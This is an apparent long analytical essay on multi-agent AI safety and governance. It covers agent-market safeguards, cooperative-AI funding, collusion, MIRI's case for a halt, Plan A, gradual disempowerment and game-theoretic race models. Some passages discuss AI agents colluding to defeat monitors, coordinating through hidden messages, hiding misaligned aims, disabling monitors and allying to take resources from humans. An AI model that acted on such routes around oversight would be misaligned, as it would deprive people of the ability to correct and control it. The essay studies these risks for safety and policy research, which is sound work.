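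If general AI could emerge from a market of agents, the market needs safety features. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls such a market a sandbox economy and classifies it by whether anyone designed it and how easily events inside it spill into the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned economy with few barriers around it to emerge by default. They would prefer a deliberately designed one with controls on what passes into the human economy, perhaps including a separate currency for agents, so that a crash among agents does less damage outside.

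*Distributional AGI Safety* turns this into a proposal with four layers of defence. The first layer is the market's own rules. Agents would reach outside data through approved channels, and people would confirm important actions before they took effect. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a sudden surge in transactions, by slowing particular agents down and, if necessary, pausing all non-essential activity. Agents would also pay for the harm they cause others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95% identical to what was already there would pay a high fee for making everyone else's searches worse.

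The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down. The third would monitor for clusters of agents that are starting to act as a single powerful system. Some of the thresholds would be secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. The fourth layer lies outside the market and consists of legal liability, insurance, international standards and limits on how much computing power any group of agents can accumulate.

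Tomašev and colleagues say that the four layers give strong protection if they mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If a single weakness defeats them all, perhaps because the same AI model runs every check, one event in ten could get through.

The plan has other difficulties, most of them acknowledged in the proposal itself. The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every channel they use is also a possible escape route. A capable network could send people more decisions than they can review. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Somebody also has to run the registry, the monitors and the emergency brake, and anyone who took control of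 them would have great power over the whole economy. Above all, companies and governments would have to cooperate to build the barriers, because if only one of them did so, agents and their owners could trade elsewhere.

*Institutional AI* works out the enforcement part in more detail. Pierucci and colleagues worry that training may not remove an AI system's unwanted goals and that a capable system may hide them. They would therefore leave the goals alone and change what the system gains by acting on them. Their main tool is a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have and the conduct that changes its standing. In one version, an agent begins as active, and repeated violations lead to a warning, a fine and then suspension. Good conduct can restore its standing. One program checks the agents' logged actions against published rules, and another applies the penalties.

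Human institutions can also rely on conscience and embarrassment. Pierucci and colleagues assume that AI systems may have neither, so every rule must carry a formal penalty. They also claim that their approach scales better than checking how every pair of agents might interact, which would take 499,500 checks for 1,000 agents and grows roughly with the square of the population. Under their approach, the rules need checking only once, and the monitor then tracks only the standing of each of the 1,000 agents. A companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that such enforcement reduced collusion in simulated markets, compared both with no governance and with telling the agents not to collude.

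This saves less work than it seems to, because someone still has to work out which combinations of innocent-looking actions are dangerous before writing rules against them. The monitor can detect only observable actions, so agents could coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary text. The penalty also has to exceed the gain from defecting, which is feasible for price-fixing but probably not when an agent can disable the monitor.

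### How much money goes into the field

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). Projects lasting one to two years can receive up to $300,000, or up to $1 million if they are more ambitious. The money is for realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, ways of overseeing large groups of agents, and systems for identity, reputation and commitment.

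That would pay for ten projects at the top rate. It is still a big step for the field. The foundation's earlier grants include $500,000 over several years for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and about $151,000 for a project on helping AI systems adapt to new teammates.

No reliable total for AI safety spending is available, but individual grants and funders give a sense of scale. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety nonprofit Redwood Research operates on a $36 million grant, more than three times the whole joint fund. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one philanthropic fund gave about $34 million in 2025, including roughly $29 million (86%) for AI work. The gap may be widening, since *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) forecasts much higher donations in 2026 than in 2025. These comparisons leave out what companies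 spend on making their own agents work together, which could be far more than the grants.

That company spending may make some charitable funding unnecessary. An assistant that can't negotiate with a hotel's booking agent is a poor product, so developers will teach their models to cooperate without grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the joint call, accepts that markets will solve some of the problems and asks applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problems they propose to study. This test is sensible because a company profits when its agents get good deals, but has much less reason to study how they might collude against the public or how thousands of agents from different companies might fail together.

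### Skill at cooperating is also skill at colluding

The main objection to investing in cooperative AI is that the abilities it develops can also do harm. An agent that can find a partner, understand what it wants and make a binding promise can also form a cartel. A mechanism that lets a state commit to peace also lets it commit to a threat, such as automatic retaliation. Reputation systems can shut out newcomers who have had no chance to earn trust. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants win better deals for their users, so people with weaker assistants could lose out in thousands of small negotiations.

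Collusion matters most for catastrophe because it could defeat the AI monitors that Barak and others rely on, as well as any models assigned to find faults in each other's work. Millions of separate agents could then act as a single agent.

Cooperative AI researchers reply that they can develop some cooperative abilities ahead of the dangerous ones. Tools that detect hidden messages between agents mainly help the people overseeing them, as do methods for checking that a party has kept its promise. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data to make models less vengeful and less inclined to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, which would reduce conflict without making the models better at bargaining. They also list limits on AI systems' power to make commitments as a research direction.

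Another reply is that harmful skills partly cancel out. Neither side gains much if both become tougher bargainers, while both benefit from getting better at finding deals. But this works only if the skills spread evenly. AI systems are likely to improve at bargaining much faster than people, and people without good AI help would get worse deals.

The reply about timing is convincing for detection and verification, which deserve funding even if the rest of the field does not. It is less convincing for general skills such as predicting what another agent will do. That skill helps with exploitation as well as honest deals, and models will probably acquire it anyway as they become more capable. How cooperative people want an AI system to be also depends on its job. A model negotiating a ceasefire should look for a compromise with the AI system on the other side, but a model monitoring that same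 system should report it and refuse any deal. Training a model to be more cooperative in general is probably much easier than training it to tell those situations apart.

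## The case that more developers mean more danger

The strongest opposition to spreading power over AI comes from researchers who think nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence safely. If they are right, every extra developer is another group that could make a fatal mistake and that would have to agree before the world could stop developing it. They also doubt that a balance of power among AI systems would protect people.

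### Less time for safety, more room for misuse

A developer with close rivals can't spend long making its AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that racing leaves developers less able to be cautious, do alignment research or notice signs of danger.

In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, said he thinks a few months of safety work won't be enough. Safety measures may take time as well as money. Developers may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some of their training runs with a different design. Testing may also miss the worst faults, because a capable misaligned system could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. A company with a three-month lead can't spend a year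 on these problems and stay ahead.

This argument depends more on rivalry than on the number of developers. Two developers who distrust each other may race as hard as ten would, and ten might all slow down if they could inspect one another's work.

Wide access also gives destructive tools to more people, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to use them. MIRI expects that if governments keep regulating AI as lightly as they do now, companies will openly release models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It doubts that investing in defensive technology would solve the problem, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Even a model that is useless for making weapons could help more groups do advanced AI research, and any pause would then have to include those groups.

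### How AI systems could strike a deal without people

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the Foresight Institute's book, points out that even if powerful AI systems restrain one another, as supporters of distribution hope, this may not help people. The systems could deal with each other voluntarily, with proper checks and balances, and still act as an unchecked government over humans.

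Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think one AI system may well pull ahead of the others. But they argue that people would be no safer with several superintelligent systems, because those systems would gain more by making a deal with each other than by fighting.

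Suppose people own 80 of the world's 100 units of resources and two AI systems own 10 each. If the two systems seize everything and the fight destroys 20 units, they can split the remaining 80 and have 40 each. Ignoring any gains from trade, they would do better to leave people alone only if the seizure destroyed more than 80 units. People's safety therefore depends on how much damage they could do in a fight, or how much they have to offer in trade. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both to be negligible against minds that think far faster and better than humans.

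Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems could scrupulously respect each other's property without recognising that people own anything, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. A system that robbed people might therefore keep its reputation with other AI systems. To show how little human law might matter, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the humans there would take over, though hard to say how or when.

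The two AI systems would still have to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third system to represent them both. People couldn't safely join such a deal because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the systems might not even need to communicate. Each could work out that the others are reasoning as it does and would accept the same deal. Copies of one model might cooperate in a similar way, but the idea is more speculative for systems with different designs and aims.

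Yudkowsky and Soares also reject rewarding AI systems for reporting one another. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare this to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding informers from a treasure chest, which lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The danger would be greatest when people were close to solving alignment, because misaligned systems would then be about to lose their last chance to take over.

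The argument depends on the strong assumptions that AI systems can defeat humanity easily and can verify each other's promises in ways people can't. It is much weaker for systems of roughly human ability, which still need people to run power stations and chip factories and can't reliably check each other's intentions.

It also assumes that none of the AI systems cares about people. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the outcome might differ if one did. This narrows their disagreement with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who expect a large population of AI systems to include some advocates for humanity. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10% chance of caring about people, the chance that at least one does is 88%, but it falls to 2% if each has a 0.1% chance. A lone advocate might bargain for enough resources to keep people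 alive, but humanity could still permanently lose control of its future.

### Would the sides be humans against AI?

Others expect future conflicts to be between mixed groups of people and AI systems. A company's AI might have more in common with the company's human shareholders than with a rival's AI. Guive Assadi gives an economic reason to expect this in *The case for AI property rights*. If a coalition of AI systems robbed humanity, each member would have to wonder whether it was next, and all of them would become less willing to work and invest. This would make seizing people's resources less profitable.

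Assadi points out that the other 49 US states could take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. They don't, partly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

The example is less reassuring than it looks, because Alaskans already belong to the group whose rights Americans respect. Yudkowsky and Soares note that until fairly recently, people often ignored the property rights of other cultures. Colonial powers protected property rights at home while they took land abroad.

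Still, it isn't obvious that AI systems would draw the line between themselves and humans. If they trust only minds they can verify, a weak system that can't understand a stronger one is in much the same position as a person. The weak system would have good reason to support a rule that protects everyone.

Much of the danger depends on how long people and AI systems need each other. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, discusses a world where AI systems have worked alongside people for decades because each did some things better than the other. By then, robbing humans might wreck the capital markets that the AI systems also use. If AI overtakes people at everything within a few years, such ties may not have time to form. Salib and Goldstein (2026) don't expect them to form by themselves. Their game-theoretic models imply that under current law, people and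 AI systems each do best by disabling or destroying the other. Like Barnett, they would give AI systems property and contract rights.

### One project, a halt or the threat of sabotage

People who fear a crowded race disagree about what should replace it. One option is a single dominant project. MIRI describes a version, based on accounts by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. A single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep the technology away from terrorists. Once far enough ahead, it could also slow down without losing its lead.

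To get that far, however, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, then build an aligned system and keep officials from using it to seize power. Kokotajlo thinks that last danger makes AI very different from nuclear weapons. A president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to win a domestic political struggle, but superintelligence would be extremely useful for that.

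Putting several governments in charge might make a power grab less likely, but they still wouldn't know how to build AI safely. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely...*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. An international AI project would also need a ban on AI development everywhere else to have time to work.

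MIRI prefers an internationally enforced halt. Its 2025 agenda calls for an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments monitor and stop dangerous AI development. Governments could do much of this by tracking specialised chips. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could proceed safely, which might take decades. If a country refused to take part, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the major powers warn it that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own survival (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*).

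Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the AI Futures Project's latest plan, doubts that such an agreement would last. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make a halt harder to enforce. Once a university could train a dangerous system on its own computers, governments might have to use authoritarian methods to stop it.

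Deterrence would require less cooperation. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner decisive power. MIRI thinks this could slow AI development but doubts it would be stable. Security at each project would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out, yet weak enough for foreign governments to monitor the work and intervene. That balance is easier to achieve while advanced AI requires many thousands of chips in one place. Sabotage could also lead to war, which the threat was meant to prevent.

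MIRI rated these three options and the current light-touch approach on four risks. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
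| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of MIRI, which favours a halt but admits that one would be difficult to achieve and would delay AI's benefits. Even though its researchers worry greatly about proliferation, they rate the risks of war and lock-in as worse under a single national project than under light-touch regulation, and the risk of loss of control as no better.

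### Plan A would slow AI down and spread it out

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a detailed story about what governments should do, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

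Neither country has to trust the other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Existing companies keep training models under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Around 2040, if they are confident that AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.

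Plan A would also spread power. Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" and wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. He expects this to happen naturally if the leaders slow down and publish their research. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040, the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The plan rejects uncoordinated distribution, in which developers race and anyone can download the best models. It bans new advanced open-weight models, although its creators say it would still work reasonably well without the ban.

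Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would make any later race much more dangerous. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the countries hold back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make AI-driven AI research about five times as fast, so a 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, a burst of progress that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same burst could take less than a day. More companies and countries would also be able to start such a burst.

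Plan A would enforce the deal by letting each side destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which discourages nuclear powers from striking first, would also discourage a country from enforcing this deal, because enforcement requires striking first. China would have particular reason to hesitate, because its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth once only the chips in storage were left. Forethought supports the basic idea of a slowdown but leans towards limiting computing power and letting software improve slowly.

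*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout and threaten each other until they agree. The essay asks why either country would give a rival that much power over its economy on those terms. It also warns that governments would have physical access to most of what people do with AI, with few safeguards against spying. The plan's creators replied that even an unstructured deal is better than the current race, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative they had considered except an indefinite shutdown.

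The deal could also benefit the countries that made it at everyone else's expense. Alexander describes the other nations as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would receive access to AI and a share of the wealth. *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that whoever builds superintelligence first will stop other countries from following, by force if necessary, so that everyone shares the risks while the United States or China keeps most of the benefits.

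A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* drew the parallel with AI systems bargaining among themselves. For any plan that shares power, the governments and companies carrying it out could choose a similar one that keeps more power for themselves. The commenter thought only an indefinite halt could avoid this. But a halt also needs powerful enforcers, and a government that secretly kept its chips running would have no competitors. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

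## The case that people could lose control gradually in a peaceful, distributed world

People could lose control of their future even if thousands of companies and several rival states shared power over AI, no AI system rebelled, no war broke out, and the systems bargained honestly with one another. This could happen if every institution had good reason to replace people with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they couldn't function without human participation. AI could remove that need, even if every system did what its owner asked.

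### What happens when institutions no longer need people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because institutions depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people and spend their wages on what others make. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, which left people free to move into more complex work. AI may be able to do that work too. If wages then disappear, people lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

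People might still live well on dividends or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need is partly why states provided schools and extended political rights. It also limits rulers, since soldiers can refuse orders and citizens can revolt. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

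The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Gulf governments provide for their citizens fairly generously but give them little political power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong about the Gulf when it claims that most citizens of rentier states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Oil wealth doesn't have to weaken democracy, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

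Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which then became training data for later models. People could get similar behaviour from another company's model with a few lines of prompting.

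A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. For instance, if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. *Token Taxes* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would also make governments more dependent on AI for revenue.

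Gradual loss of control is a problem for the idea that distributed institutions check one another's power. A court can stop a ministry from breaking the law, but it has no obvious reason to stop the ministry from automating, especially if the court is automating too.

### Ten companies that automate their managers

This could happen without anyone making a foolish decision. Suppose ten companies sell chairs for $100 each. A chair costs $96 to make, so the profit is $4. One company replaces its managers with AI and cuts its costs to $93 a chair. It earns $7 a chair until the others copy it and competition lowers the price to $97. They all earn $4 again, but a company that had kept its managers would earn only $1.

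Next, the companies stop paying people to review the AI's decisions. The cost of making a chair falls to $91 and the price falls to $95. A company that kept the reviewers would earn $2 a chair, and one that had never automated would lose $1.

Customers save $5 and the owners earn the same $4 as before. If the owners would have preferred to keep people in charge, they were in a social dilemma, because each gained by automating first and none could afford to be last. Putting people back in charge also gets harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that AI may soon do, so eventually few would know how to run a chair company.

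In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines people gradually losing control as companies in nearly every industry automate. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that they are doing any harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, water and oxygen.

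Critch tells the story several ways. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition drives the process, whoever carries out each step, so fixing one company's AI would not be enough to stop it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off.

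The story assumes that companies adopt whatever is most efficient. A reviewer of Critch's post pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object. It is also unclear why a company whose AI does what shareholders want would let those shareholders starve.

Competition alone doesn't explain this well, because keeping people alive takes only a small share of a rich economy's income. Suppose one group of owners reinvests 95% of its income and lives on the rest, while its rivals reinvest 99%. If both earn the same returns, the group's wealth grows about 6,900-fold in the time its rivals' wealth grows 10,000-fold, so its wealth relative to theirs falls by less than a third. Critch's ending is more plausible if the AI managers' aims drift away from what the owners want after people stop checking. Misalignment therefore plays a bigger part than it first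 appears.

### When AI agents cooperate too smoothly

Cooperation among AI agents could speed up the loss of human control. Today, a person usually has to approve a contract or large payment, and can first ask what the deal is for. The contracts, reputation systems and automatic payments that let AI agents trust each other also make it possible for them to make deals without that person's approval.

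Suppose an order passes through five companies, and a manager at each takes a day to approve it. AI agents could do the approvals in minutes. If four of the companies automate, the fifth holds up the order, and the others have reason to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar warning from Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expect companies to favour fully automated partners. In Critch's story, the companies also stop using ordinary money because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with no paper trail.

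A monitor looking for collusion might find nothing wrong, since each agent is doing what its company wants. But Critch also wants more cooperation, through arrangements that reduce the pressure on companies to compete. Cooperative AI research could therefore help if it made it easier for rivals to agree on limits, but it could do harm if it mainly made automated trade faster.

### Natural selection among AI systems

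Competition might also change what AI systems are like. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection will tend to favour selfish AI. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Selection can happen whenever systems differ and people copy the successful ones more often.

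For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. If such agents start with 1% of the market and multiply 10% faster than law-abiding agents in each round of copying, they will have most of the market after 50 rounds.

Selection has a larger effect when many different systems compete, which is awkward for supporters of distributed power. In Hendrycks's optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, one trustworthy laboratory supplies most of the world's AI. But people influence which systems succeed. If courts catch rule-breaking agents often enough to make them unprofitable, companies will copy law-abiding ones instead, so the danger is greatest where agents can hide what they do.

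### Would owners and voters keep control?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes special corporations for AI agents, considers the objection that these corporations would speed up human disempowerment. It answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that people could keep these rights while real power moved elsewhere. As officials leave more decisions to AI, they get less practice making them, until they lack the expertise and standing to overrule it. The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power, but English kings noticed what they were losing, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to break their power.

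Tom Davidson makes a stronger argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that even if people stop earning wages, some of them will still own the companies and the AI, so they will receive the income. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

This offers little protection to people who own almost nothing. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group. He thinks that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

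Wealthy owners can also lose power to newcomers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, not to AIs. Davidson's argument still leaves most people at risk of losing power, but it makes it harder to see how everyone would lose it.

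People can hand decisions to AI without losing control. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that would make them better. Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation an existential danger when people permanently lose the means to revise it. By that standard, shareholders who can still dismiss their AI manager have kept control, even if they never do any work.

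### Would slow adoption give people time to adapt?

People may have longer to respond than these stories suggest. *AI as Normal Technology*, a project by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting society to adopt it. A review in Jotwell, a journal about recent legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. Building a better language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most recent progress has been invention, and that diffusion takes much longer.

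According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. METR's time horizons show that AI models have improved very quickly. But time horizons measure what models can do, and are weak evidence of how soon a ministry will let AI make its decisions.

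Slow change gives people time to write laws and train auditors, but they have to use it. The chair companies could take 30 years to automate and still find it too expensive to go back. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. Early signs may also be falsely reassuring. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow early in automation but collapse before it is complete.

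People may well fight back before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He expects political movements and serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. That would make a gradual, peaceful loss of control less likely, though the conflict could be dangerous too.

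To respond in time, people need to know how much influence they have lost, and research on measuring this is at an early stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It separates a person's loss of power in a particular situation from the more permanent kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military AI, the concept still needs a formal definition. It suggests tracking institutions over time to detect a loss of human control before the worst effects occur.

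### Could AI help people stay in charge?

AI could also strengthen oversight, as Barak hopes it will in courts and legislatures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated institutions. Davidson says millions of AI systems could work on alignment while the economy changes. He thinks truthful AI advisers would warn presidents and company heads who were about to lose control, and that these leaders would have strong reasons to act.

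A warning may not be enough, because the chair makers could all have known where they were heading and still been unable to stop without an agreement. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could reach one, since they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke it.

Spreading power more widely could make it harder to agree to keep people in charge. When Davidson tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models. In this scenario, customers choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and the people who want honest advice become a shrinking minority. If only a few parties hold power, they can agree more easily, but they may agree to keep that power for themselves.

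## Game-theoretic models of racing, restraint and peace with AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the intuition that a few developers can hold back more easily than many. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses only how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

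After that, only the winner's safety level matters, which equals the probability that the winner's AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is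 worth *s* × *e*. The price is that its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *μ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of one half, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams with the same enmity choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions, which reduces the chance to zero.

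Information changes these results. The table gives the chance of disaster in three situations, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with *μ* still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

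In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety because it can't win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1, so a close race is extremely dangerous.

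Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. With *μ* at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and to trust each other. However, much of the case for a single developer follows from their model's assumptions. In the model, a team with no rivals would take full precautions and never fail, because full precautions guarantee safety. MIRI thinks even a careful monopolist might well fail. The model also leaves out what a successful winner does with its power, so it includes the main drawback of distributing power and none of the benefits.

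### Two firms that can watch each other and respond

Real developers see what their rivals release and can speed up or slow down in response, rather than choosing a safety level once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. It appeared in September, the month Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing frontier AI.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race) and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability the world can handle, given the state of alignment research and institutions, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

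A firm's profit rises at rate *α* as its own capability grows and falls at rate *β* as its rival's grows, with *α* larger than *β*. If both firms race, each profit therefore grows at rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, each profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*).

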